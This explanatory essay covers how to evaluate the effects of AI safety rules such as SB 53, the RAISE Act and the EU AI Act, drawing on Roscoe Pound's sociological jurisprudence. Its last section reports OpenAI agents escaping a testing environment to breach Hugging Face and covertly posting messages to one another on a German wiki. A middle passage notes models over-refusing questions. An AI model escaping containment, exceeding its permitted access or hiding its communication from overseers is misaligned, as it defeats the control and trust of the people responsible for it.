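# Evaluating the social effects of AI safety rules and choosing who evaluates them

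## What AI safety rules are and what it means to evaluate them

An AI safety rule is a binding or self-imposed requirement meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Legislatures write some of these rules, and the companies that build AI models (developers) write others for themselves. Evaluating a rule means finding out whether companies follow it, whether they or their users act differently because of it, and whether fewer people come to harm as a result.

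Statutes are one kind of AI safety rule. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before, and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The bills cover subjects from deepfakes to biased decision-making software to AI systems that escape human control.

### The kinds of rule

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can punish breaches. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law of this kind for the most advanced models. It covers "frontier models", meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The central section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires these developers to write,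 publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A voluntary commitment has no such force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the one-page text commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the pact "morally binding",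 but it contains no penalties.

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies usually set thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the developer commits to having certain safeguards in place before release. Developers were writing these documents before any state required them to. The legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

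A model constitution, or model specification, is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's "model spec". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use human and AI feedback during training to grade a model's outputs against such specifications, then adjust the model to match them more closely. Some systems can also retrieve the specification before they answer. SB 53 applies to the company, but a constitution applies to the model, so checking compliance with a constitution requires looking at what the model does. Kolt and colleagues describe the results of current training methods as mixed, since models still produce false statements, leak private information and flatter their users.

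These kinds overlap. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois let a developer decide much of what its framework says, then make the framework legally binding. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A drawback is that a company with a vaguer framework has less to comply with.

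### Which rules are in force

As of December 2026 the main rules stand as follows.

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts.
- Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its central duties, the framework and a yearly independent audit, start only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
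- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, by the account in the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026). Models above 10²⁵ operations carry extra duties, among them adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- The White House accord has no legal force but does have dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, as reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

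Older summaries of these laws can be out of date. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) gives New York's threshold for critical harm as 100 deaths, which was correct in January, but the amended law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The summary also notes that the EU Act requires model evaluation and risk assessment but not, strictly speaking, a safety framework. A separate Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, suggests using a framework to meet those requirements.

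A rule produces no record to evaluate until it applies. California's law has applied for eleven months and the EU's duties for sixteen, but New York's and Illinois's laws do not apply yet.

### From rule to outcome

Any rule that reduces harm does so through a chain with four links: the rule, compliance, changed behaviour and the outcome. Compliance means that those bound by the rule do what it requires. Changed behaviour is what companies or users then do differently. The outcome is what the rule is meant to improve, such as the number of people harmed.

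The chain is easier to see in a small rule than in a large one. Since 2025 New York has enforced a law on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, operators must regularly notify users that they are interacting with a bot, and must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. An evaluator could study the notice alone, with self-harm among users as the outcome. Operators comply if they show the notice as often as the law requires. Behaviour changes if some users who see it spend less time with the chatbot or turn to a friend. The outcome improves if those users are then less likely to hurt themselves.

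Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Every operator might comply by displaying the notice, but it would have no effect if every user dismissed it without reading it. Or users might cut their hours by half and be no safer, because the hours were a symptom of their distress rather than a cause.

Some invented numbers show how quickly an effect can shrink on the way down. Suppose 90% of users get the notice, 10% of those who get it cut back, and cutting back halves a person's risk. If the risk is spread evenly over users, total harm falls by

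0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045,

or 4.5%. An inspector who looked only at compliance would report a score of 90%. Pushing compliance up to 100% would raise the reduction in harm to just 5%, whereas a better notice, one that moved 20% of readers instead of 10%, would double it to 9%. The weak link here is the step from compliance to behaviour, and nobody would find it by counting notices.

Critics have located SB 53's weakness at about the same point. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the means to safety. The law thus relies on customers, investors, journalists and officials to read what developers publish and press them to do better. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the law for making companies describe their safety work without making them prove that it prevents harm. SB 53 does not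 define an adequate risk assessment or forbid the release of a model that fails one. The essay cites evidence from other fields, namely that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved obesity.

The point about the missing standards is a fair reading of the statute, but the analogies are weaker. A crash that happened despite disclosure shows only that disclosure was not enough to prevent it. An evaluator needs to know whether the crash would have been worse, or come earlier, with no disclosure at all, and we can't learn that from the crash alone.

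### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule. The effect of a rule is the difference between what did happen and the counterfactual:

effect = (outcome with the rule) − (outcome without the rule).

A rule can reduce harm even in a year when total harm rises. In the chatbot notice example, again with invented figures, suppose 300 users came to harm in the year before the rule and 382 in the year after, while the number of people using companion chatbots grew by a third. Without the rule, harm would also have grown by a third, to 400. The notice cut that by a modest 4.5%, or 18 people. A newspaper comparing only the two yearly counts would reasonably report that harm rose by 82 and that the rule had failed.

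Comparing harm with the previous year can also overstate a rule's effect. If companion chatbots had gone out of fashion, 200 people might have been harmed without any rule, and the same notice would have reduced that number to 191. Officials could then announce a fall of 109 since the previous year, although their rule had prevented only 9 cases.

Nobody ever observes the 400 or the 200, because New York in 2026 either has the rule or does not. An evaluator has to estimate the missing number from other evidence, such as data from a state without the rule or the trend before the rule began. Most of the difficulty of evaluation is making that estimate believable.

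Large developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53, which complicates the counterfactual. If Anthropic would have published its framework anyway, finding it on the company's website in 2026 is evidence of compliance but almost no evidence that the law had an effect. The law's effect might instead be on developers that had no framework, or in making developers keep earlier commitments. A developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If these requirements led a company to keep an expensive test that it would otherwise have quietly dropped in 2027, that effect would be very hard to detect, because outsiders would see only a company carrying on as before.

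### Four activities that share a name

"Evaluation" can refer to several kinds of work. In AI development, it usually means testing a model. Researchers give the model tasks and record what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw.

A compliance audit examines the company's conduct. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor from 2028. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and explain any material deviations. The auditor may also read the results of model tests, but a finding on compliance does not show whether a model is dangerous. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a model with alarming capabilities if the framework allows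 it, or skip half the tests it promised and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

Forecasters estimate a rule's effects before it is adopted, while legislators are choosing between options. They reason from theory and from experience with similar rules. The Stanford essay on SB 53 uses a similar method, although it appeared after the law was signed. It argues from examples in finance and food labelling and cites nothing that happened under the law itself.

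An ex post evaluation is a study of what a rule has changed, done after the rule takes effect. Unlike model tests, audits and forecasts, it compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Tests and audits can supply data for the evaluation, and a forecast can supply the hypothesis, but none of them can replace it. If every model passes its tests and every company passes its audit, the rule may be the cause, or the companies may already have been careful before it took effect.

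So far, governments have mostly provided for the other activities. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks, which combines model testing with something close to auditing. The external auditors under the White House accord will assess whether each company's safeguards are working. New York and Illinois will also publish yearly reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, with aggregated figures on serious incidents and any recommended changes to the law. Neither statute lists an estimate of the law's effects among the contents of these reports, though officials could include one.

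Anyone who attempts such an estimate will face two questions. The first is how much anyone can learn about the effects of these rules when the rules are months old, the technology keeps changing, and the worst harms they address may never have happened. The second is who can be relied on to learn it. The people best placed to know whether a rule works are often the developers it binds, who wrote the frameworks, run most of the tests and hold the records. The state laws let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, and New York exempts the incident reports they file from its public records law.

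## The legal tradition of judging rules by their social effects

By about 1910 some American lawyers were arguing that courts and legislatures should judge a legal rule by its effects on society. Roscoe Pound (1870–1964), later dean of Harvard Law School, turned this view into a research programme and called it sociological jurisprudence (jurisprudence is the theory of law). He and his successors ran into many of the problems that evaluators of AI safety rules now face, including that the facts they gathered often changed nothing.

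### Deduction from fixed concepts

Pound criticised a style of judging that he called mechanical. A judge who works this way starts from a general concept, such as property or freedom of contract, treats its content as settled, and deduces the answer to the case. The judge does not consider how that answer will affect the people who must live with it. German scholars had organised whole bodies of law this way in the nineteenth century. One of them, Rudolf von Jhering, turned against the method and wrote a satire about a heaven of legal concepts, where theorists could enjoy their ideas without contact with life.

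Critics cited *Lochner v. New York* (1905) more than any other American case. New York had limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week, and the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Constitution forbids a state to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and that liberty includes the freedom to make contracts. Because the limit stopped bakers and employers from agreeing on longer hours, the majority considered it invalid unless it protected health or safety. They decided that it did not, largely because people did not commonly think of baking as an unhealthy trade. Justice Harlan, dissenting, quoted medical writers on flour dust, damaged lungs and early deaths.

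Pound attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1908 article *Mechanical Jurisprudence*. He argued that courts were drawing conclusions from freedom of contract without asking how those conclusions would work in a real workplace, where they could produce the opposite of freedom. For example, a baker who needs the job takes the hours on offer. Pound still saw a place for system in law. He began the article with the English jurist Frederick Pollock's remark that modern law has to be scientific and artificial because modern societies demand full, equal and exact justice. Pound therefore treated system as a means to justice and judged it by its results.

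Two years later, *Law in Books and Law in Action* (Pound, 1910) gave the problem its best-known name. It opens with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn trying to dig their friend Jim out of a locked cabin. Huck wants to use old picks, but Tom has read that prisoners always dig their way out with case-knives, a kind of table knife, so the boys dig with knives until their hands blister. Then Tom asks for a case-knife, accepts the pickaxe that Huck hands him, and goes on digging without a word. Pound thought lawyers had been doing this for centuries, keeping the old rule in words and using something else in practice. American law books promised suspects protection from compulsory questioning, while police routinely used the "third degree". Judges carefully instructed juries on the law, and juries decided by what their neighbours would think fair.

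Pound proposed that lawyers stop scolding the public for lawlessness and instead write rules that practice could conform to, with a quick and cheap way of applying them.

His phrase covers two gaps that are easily confused. Officials may depart from the written rule, as the police did, or they may apply it faithfully while everyone else behaves as before. An evaluator who finds that harm has not fallen needs to know which has happened, because stricter enforcement can close the first gap but may do nothing about the second.

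### Pound's programme

Pound set out a six-point programme for scholars and lawmakers in "The Scope and Purpose of Sociological Jurisprudence", which the *Harvard Law Review* published in three parts in 1911 and 1912.

1. Study the actual social effects of legal institutions and doctrines. The encyclopedia entry *Pound, Roscoe* gives the reason: law is only one means of social control, so a lawmaker needs to study its effects in relation to the others.
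2. Study society, as well as law, before legislating. Drafters already compared the statutes of different places. Pound wanted them to find out how those statutes had worked.
3. Study how to make rules effective. Money, for example, cannot adequately repay a badly injured worker, and Pound thought that training for a new life might do better.
4. Write a social history of law, which would explain what need produced an old doctrine and what the doctrine then did.
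5. Reach reasonable and just results in individual cases, which Pound thought courts had too often sacrificed to certainty.
6. Direct all of this towards achieving the purposes of law more effectively.

The first point is close to what people now call ex post evaluation, and the second is close to forecasting. The fifth, a request to judges, drew much of the criticism about predictability.

Pound said much less about method. A scholar who accepted all six points would still not know how to separate the effect of a statute from the effects of everything else that happened in the same years. The programme has no counterfactual, and much of the early work done in its spirit also lacks one.

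### Pound's predecessors and allies

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the Supreme Court, had laid the groundwork for this approach. He wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that the law had developed more from experience than from logic. In "The Path of the Law" (1897) he predicted that the future of legal study belonged to people who knew statistics and economics, and he asked whether anyone had better evidence than a blind guess that the criminal law did more good than harm. Holmes did not investigate that question himself. In his *Lochner* dissent, he argued mainly that judges should let a majority put its economic opinions into law. That position lets legislatures experiment but does not require anyone to check the results.

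Eugen Ehrlich, who taught law in Czernowitz, on the eastern edge of the Austrian Empire, used the name "living law" for the rules that people actually follow in families, villages and businesses, whether or not the state has written them down. The Austrian civil code let children keep what they earned, but Ehrlich reported that peasant parents around him collected a working child's wages, and nobody seemed to object. Pound usually compared the official rule with what officials did, while Ehrlich started from what people did and asked whether the official rule mattered at all. The same approach would suit a study of AI companies. A developer's engineers may share an unwritten sense of which test results are bad enough to delay a release, and that norm may govern them more than the published safety framework does.

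In Germany, Philipp Heck and others developed the jurisprudence of interests. They held that a statute settles a conflict between groups who want different things. When a statute does not cover a case, the judge should identify the conflicting interests and weigh them as the legislature did. Heck's approach lets judges consider social consequences but not choose new priorities.

In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921), Benjamin Cardozo, a New York judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that judges use logic, history and custom, and also a "method of sociology", by which they ask what the welfare of society requires. The first three are usually enough. His best-known opinion, *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), illustrates the fourth. A car wheel had collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer and so had no contract with Buick. Older cases mostly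 limited a manufacturer's duty of care to its direct customers. Cardozo held Buick responsible because a carmaker knows that the dealer will not be the one driving. Also in 1921, he called for a "ministry of justice", a permanent body to watch how the law worked and tell the legislature what to repair. New York created a Law Revision Commission along these lines in 1934.

The legal realists, a loose group of American law professors in the 1920s and 1930s, took the next step by gathering statistics. They included Karl Llewellyn, Underhill Moore, Herman Oliphant and William O. Douglas, and Pound partly inspired the last three. In 1931, Llewellyn listed the points the realists had in common, including the view that people should evaluate any part of the law by its effects. Pound complained the same year that some of them assumed masses of figures were meaningful on their own.

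### Two early attempts

The first famous use of social facts in an American court came before the programme was complete. Oregon had limited women in factories and laundries to ten hours' work a day, and Curt Muller, a laundry owner convicted of breaking the law, challenged it. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer and future Supreme Court justice, defended the law in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908). About two of his brief's 113 pages were ordinary legal argument. Most of the rest were extracts that Josephine Goldmark and her colleagues at the National Consumers' League, a reform group, had collected from factory inspectors, doctors and official commissions in America and Europe. The Supreme Court counted over ninety reports, noted that they were not legal authorities in the technical sense, and upheld the law unanimously.

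The Brandeis brief was a turning point in advocacy, but it did not evaluate Oregon's law. Nobody measured the health of Oregon laundry workers before and after the law passed in 1903, or compared them with workers in a state without a limit. Goldmark's team collected opinions, many of them from people with long experience, and chose the ones that helped their case. That was enough, because Brandeis only had to persuade the Court that a legislature could reasonably believe that long hours harmed women. The strategy also had a drawback, since the Court relied heavily on the idea that women were physically weaker and had to be protected as future mothers. States later used the same reasoning to defend laws that kept women out of night work.

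The second attempt involved real counting. In 1921 Pound and Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard colleague, directed a survey of criminal justice in Cleveland, Ohio, and published the results in 1922. Cleveland believed that it was living through a crime wave. The survey's staff measured the space that the city's newspapers gave to crime in January 1919 and set it beside the number of crimes reported. As the biographical article *Roscoe Pound* recounts, the results were these:

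| January 1919 | Newspaper space on crime | Crimes reported |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 925 inches | 345 |
| Second half | 6,642 inches | 363 |

Press coverage of crime grew to about seven times its former level while reported crime rose by 5%. Pound and Frankfurter concluded that the press had largely manufactured the crime wave. Frightened residents still demanded action, and police and officials who wanted to keep public support complied. This made wrongful convictions more likely and sentences harsher than the offences deserved.

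The survey compared only two halves of one month, a small sample, and it counted reported crimes, which can differ from crimes committed. The claim that headlines led to harsher sentences also rests more on argument than on the counts, because nobody could observe how Cleveland's courts would have behaved with calmer newspapers. Even so, the survey tested a belief that was driving policy against counts that could have contradicted it, which the Brandeis brief did not attempt. The counts did contradict the belief. The same check is worth making on AI incidents, where a rise in press reports could reflect more harm, more users or just more journalists covering the subject.

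### Why the counting changed little law

Some of the research that followed was ambitious. Johns Hopkins University opened an Institute of Law in 1928, where Oliphant and others gathered statistics on the courts of Maryland and Ohio. Douglas studied bankrupts to find out why they had failed. At Yale, Moore had observers record how long drivers left their cars on the streets of New Haven under different parking rules, and he published the results with Charles Callahan in 1943. Moore's project came closest to an ex post evaluation, since he could compare behaviour with and without a rule, but lawyers mostly treated it as a curiosity.

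Part of the trouble was that many of these projects began without a question. Researchers counted lawsuits by type, length and outcome, hoping the totals would suggest reforms. But a legislator who learned that half of a court's cases ended in settlement still wouldn't know what to change. The parties could be reaching sensible agreements, or delay could be wearing the poorer side down, and the count would be the same. To learn whether a new procedure would help, someone would have had to try it in some courts and compare the results with those in courts that hadn't adopted it. In 1969, long after most of the realists had moved on to other work, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a general case for treating reforms as experiments.

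Judges could ignore facts they did not want. When Frankfurter defended a minimum wage for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), he gave the Supreme Court a brief of about a thousand pages on wages and living costs. It was far longer than the similar brief that the winning side had filed in *Muller* fifteen years earlier. The majority found such material "interesting but only mildly persuasive" and struck the law down.

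The research also ran out of money and people. The Johns Hopkins institute closed in 1933, during the Depression, and several leading realists left for jobs in Roosevelt's government. Douglas's career suggests that the academic work had lacked a specific question, access to the evidence, and a reader with the power to legislate. He had all three when he joined the new Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 to investigate how committees of investors behaved when companies went bankrupt. Congress had ordered the study, the commission could compel witnesses to testify, and the findings helped shape a reform of bankruptcy law in 1938 and a statute protecting bondholders in 1939, though his methods were not much more scientific than in his academic studies. An outside evaluator of AI safety rules who lacks all three will probably do no better than the professors did.

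### Objections

The oldest objection is that facts alone cannot determine what a rule should aim at. Suppose a study finds that a warning notice on companion chatbots slightly reduces self-harm but also drives away lonely users who found the conversations comforting. More data would not settle whether that trade is worth making. The Cleveland survey raised the same difficulty. The law-review article *Theory and Application of Roscoe Pound's Sociological Jurisprudence* returns to the survey and considers whether a city should try to prevent crime, for instance by rehabilitating offenders, or to control it through efficient administration. Someone who wants efficiency may see a suspended sentence as a failure of the system, while someone who wants rehabilitation may see it as a success.

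Llewellyn proposed that scholars first establish what a rule does, keeping their own wishes out of it as far as they can, and then return to what it ought to do. Pound came to put more weight on ideals. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *Pound on the Ideal Element of Law*, he argued that the ideals a legal profession inherits often matter more than the text of its rules, especially in new cases where several starting points have equal authority. The foreword to *The Ideal Element in Law* lists the goals of law among the problems that most occupied Pound in his last years.

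Llewellyn's answer seems right where a rule has a stated aim. An evaluator doesn't need a view on how much deaths matter relative to other things to report that a statute meant to reduce deaths has not done so. The answer helps less when a legislature has stated several conflicting aims, or none, because the choice of what to measure then favours one side. An honest evaluator has to disclose this.

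Another worry is predictability. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model wants to know which duties will apply. If a judge or regulator decides this afterwards by looking at consequences, the developer cannot plan, and two companies that did the same thing may receive different treatment because one was unlucky.

Pound replied in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Law* (1922) that fixed rules suit property and commerce, where one promissory note is much like another and people need to rely on the result. Human conduct, he argued, needs looser standards, such as reasonable care, because no two cases of negligence are alike. AI safety rules already include both kinds. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is a fixed rule, crude but easy to check beforehand. The "reasonable efforts" that New York asks of companion chatbot operators are a standard,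 and operators will learn what it means partly from how officials apply it.

The objection has force against a judge who decides each case by its expected effects. It has much less against a legislature that studies a rule for three years and then amends it for the future, because everyone can rely on the old text until the new one takes effect. Frequent amendments still make the law less predictable, and New York changed its RAISE Act within months of the governor's first signature. But a fixed text doesn't guarantee predictability either, since someone who had read only the law books in 1910 would have made poor predictions about what happened in police stations.

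The most serious objection is that somebody must choose whose interests count. Pound proposed that law should satisfy as many human claims as possible with the least sacrifice, and he sorted the claims into individual, public and social interests, but he did not thereby establish how much weight each should get. *Roscoe Pound's Sociological Jurisprudence* (2014) goes further and argues that the school rejected individual rights altogether, quoting Pound's statement that jurisprudence had "definitively abandoned" natural rights. If rights are only interests to be weighed, a large enough benefit to the majority can outweigh any individual right.

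*Buck v. Bell* (1927) shows how badly this can go. Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld the forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck under a Virginia law on the ground that the public welfare justified it. Although he had once asked for statistics, he did not ask for any in this case. Buck lost a basic freedom because of a prediction about society that was based on false eugenic science, and later research contradicted what the state's witnesses had said about her family.

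Defenders of the tradition can say that *Buck* was a failure to examine effects, and that careful study would have exposed the flaws in the state's evidence. That is true, but the sterilisation would have been wrong even if the forecast had been sound. A better reply is that effects do not decide everything. Rights can limit which rules a legislature may adopt, and evidence about effects can then help it choose among the rest. Deducing rules from concepts had always involved choosing between interests too. The *Lochner* majority favoured employers over bakers while appearing only to reason about liberty. A study that lists who gained and who lost at least lets the losers see what happened to them, provided that the people who chose whom to list included them.

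### Jurisprudence in recent work on AI

Recent work on AI rules draws on legal theory again, though mostly on a different branch. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), compares AI models to judges because both have to apply general language to situations its authors did not foresee. He relies mainly on three theorists of how judges interpret law. H. L. A. Hart held that a rule has a clear core and a vague edge, so a ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers some things and leaves others doubtful. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should choose the reading that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. Cass Sunstein held that lawyers mostly reason by analogy from case to case, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the deep reasons for it.

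Caputo likens Dworkin's approach to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having one model grade another's answers against its constitution. He likens Sunstein's to a proposal to guide models with a library of decided cases. Caputo would combine the two by having members of the public debate principles and then judge sample cases that a model generates from them, which would show the model what "fairness" should mean in practice. He wants experiments to test which combinations improve a model's alignment.

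The sociological school is almost absent. Holmes appears in passing, and Pound, Ehrlich and the realists do not appear. Jhering's heaven of concepts is mentioned, by way of Hart, as the hope of a rule so complete that no doubtful cases remain. Jhering's complaint that legal concepts had lost contact with life is left out.

Caputo describes models that were trained on human ratings to be harmless and learned to refuse any question near a sensitive subject, because raters had rewarded evasion. Constitutional AI reduced the problem, and its models explained their refusals. As a matter of interpretation, the earlier models applied "harmless" too broadly and the later ones applied it better. Pound would have asked what happened to the people whose questions were refused. Some may have found worse advice elsewhere, some may have given up on a reasonable question, and a few may have been planning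 harm. Whether the rule made anyone safer depends on which of these cases was common, and interpreting the word "harmless" cannot establish that.

Caputo addresses the problem of whose interests count. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand people to suggest and vote on principles for a model, then reduced the results to 75 principles. The model trained on them performed as well as one trained on the company's own list and showed less bias. But the participants had split into two groups, which disagreed on questions such as whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and the smaller group's principles did not make the list. Caputo proposes adding higher principles that protect minorities, as a bill of rights does.

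In their survey of "legal alignment", Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the content of law, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, and copy legal structures such as the duties an agent owes to a client. Their proposed tests mostly measure whether a system obeys the law. For example, a tester could ask a coding agent to build a website and check whether it uses copyrighted material. They come closer to Pound's approach when they recommend observing deployed systems "in the wild" and reporting the harm that results when systems break the law. They also mention that debate over the real-world effects of statutes helps lawmakers improve them. However, they do not cite Pound, and they cite Llewellyn only on how lawyers exploit loopholes.

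They nevertheless arrive at his distinction between law in books and law in action, by considering what would happen if laws were obeyed perfectly. Legislatures write many laws expecting that people will sometimes break them and that officials will sometimes not enforce them. They point out that a self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law could disrupt practices the public quietly accepts, such as speeding in a medical emergency. Perfect compliance would then change the law's effects even though its text stayed the same, and a test that measured only obedience would still give the car a perfect score.

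Kolt and colleagues argue that law gets its authority mainly from the legitimate process that produces it, though they accept that some laws are unjust. A legitimate process can also produce a rule that has no effect. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose idea of "legal endogeneity" they borrow, studied how this can happen. After Congress banned discrimination at work, American employers set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination, so employers had in effect helped define what obeying the law meant. Kolt and colleagues use the idea to warn about AI systems that might one day help write their own rules. It applies at least as well to AI companies, which write the frameworks that SB 53 holds them to.

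## Stating what a rule is for and finding data on it

Pound told lawyers to study the effects of rules but said little about how. Before collecting data, an evaluator reads what the lawmakers wanted, writes down how the rule should bring it about, and picks something to measure at each step from rule to outcome. The evaluator then records the values of those measures from before the rule took effect. The order matters because someone who looks at the data first can usually find an aim that the rule achieved.

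### Aim, mechanism, measure, baseline

Lawmakers often state a statute's aim near the beginning. The California Legislature opened *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with findings, including that timely incident reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", so that the government can monitor, assess and respond. The Legislature also said that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

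The legislative record helps explain this emphasis on information. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, objecting that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and capabilities (veto message quoted in the July version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He then convened a group of experts, who set out a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 followed from it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad policies and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues read SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. If they are right, a good result in 2026 would be a better-informed legislature, and the number of people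 harmed that year would be a poor test of the law.

The next step is to write out the mechanism by which the rule is meant to work. For incident reporting, the mechanism is roughly that when a model does something dangerous, the developer notices, decides that the event qualifies, and reports it on time. Officials then understand the report and warn others or change the rules, and similar events become rarer. Writing this down shows what the rule assumes, including that the developer will notice the event.

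Each link then needs a measure. An evaluator could measure compliance by the share of qualifying incidents that developers report on time, changed behaviour by the number of official warnings, inquiries or amendments that draw on a report, and the outcome by how often the same kind of failure recurs. The state has records only of the incidents that developers report, so the evaluator has to find the total number of qualifying incidents from another source.

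A baseline is a measurement from before the rule. Company practice can have a useful baseline, but the number of reports California receives cannot, because the duty to file them began only in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) compared developers' practices in November 2025. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem, while the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. This comparison is worth having, although Google DeepMind may have a framework that the institute did not find. The companies may also have been preparing for SB 53 by November, since Newsom had signed it on September 29. A baseline from before the bill looked likely to pass would be less likely to reflect such preparation.

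A baseline for New York can be recorded only until January 1, 2027. That baseline will be compromised, because the same developers will by then have spent a year under California's law.

### Several aims, or none

Many rules have more than one aim. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists four of the Commission's aims for Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. They are early detection of risks, accountability, swift intervention and public confidence in AI. These aims can conflict. If companies start reporting honestly, officials will detect more risks, but the public may well become less confident in AI.

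It is better to measure each of the four aims separately, because averaging them into one score would hide differences between the results. It is also better to follow the rule's text where it ranks the aims, and otherwise to publish all the results so that readers with different priorities can weigh them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions of an incident reporting system. For example, reports need to be fast if the system is meant to warn other companies, but careful if it is meant to assign blame.

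When a rule has no stated aim, an evaluator can infer one from its definitions and exemptions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks by models acting without human oversight, and models that escape control. A reader could tell from that list what the drafters feared, even without the law's findings. Earlier drafts also show what the legislature considered and dropped. A developer's safety framework has no committee analysis behind it, so the evaluator may have to ask the people who wrote it, and they have some reason to name an aim they have already met. The evaluator should therefore write down the inferred aim and at least one plausible alternative before seeing any results.

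### Sources of data

No single source covers the whole chain.

| Source | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Details that only the developer has | Leave out whatever the developer missed or judged not to qualify |
| Public incident databases | Events across many companies and countries | Follow press coverage and can count one event twice |
| Administrative and health records | Long series that start before the rule | Rarely record whether AI was involved |
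| Surveys | Harm that nobody reported | Mistaken answers can swamp rare harms |
| Material scraped from the web | Behaviour as it happened, without the company's permission | Misses private and deleted material |
| Test applications and complaints | How an organisation treats cases that differ in one respect | Cover only situations the testers thought of |
| Developers' usage logs | What very large numbers of users did | The developer decides what to keep, classify and release |

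The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public database of AI incidents, with entries partly written by AI software. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models (programs that pursue a task on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The database has two entries that appear to describe this breach. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated July 21, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that no customer data was stolen. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated July 28, names ChatGPT, adds four other platforms, and reports that data was taken. A researcher counting entries would find two incidents, and would rate their severity differently.

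Scraped material can reveal what neither companies nor officials have announced. Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to post messages to one another. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives roughly 18,000 posts, so even counts from a public record need a clearly defined unit. The researchers knew the agents were OpenAI's only because the agents identified themselves, though OpenAI later confirmed it.

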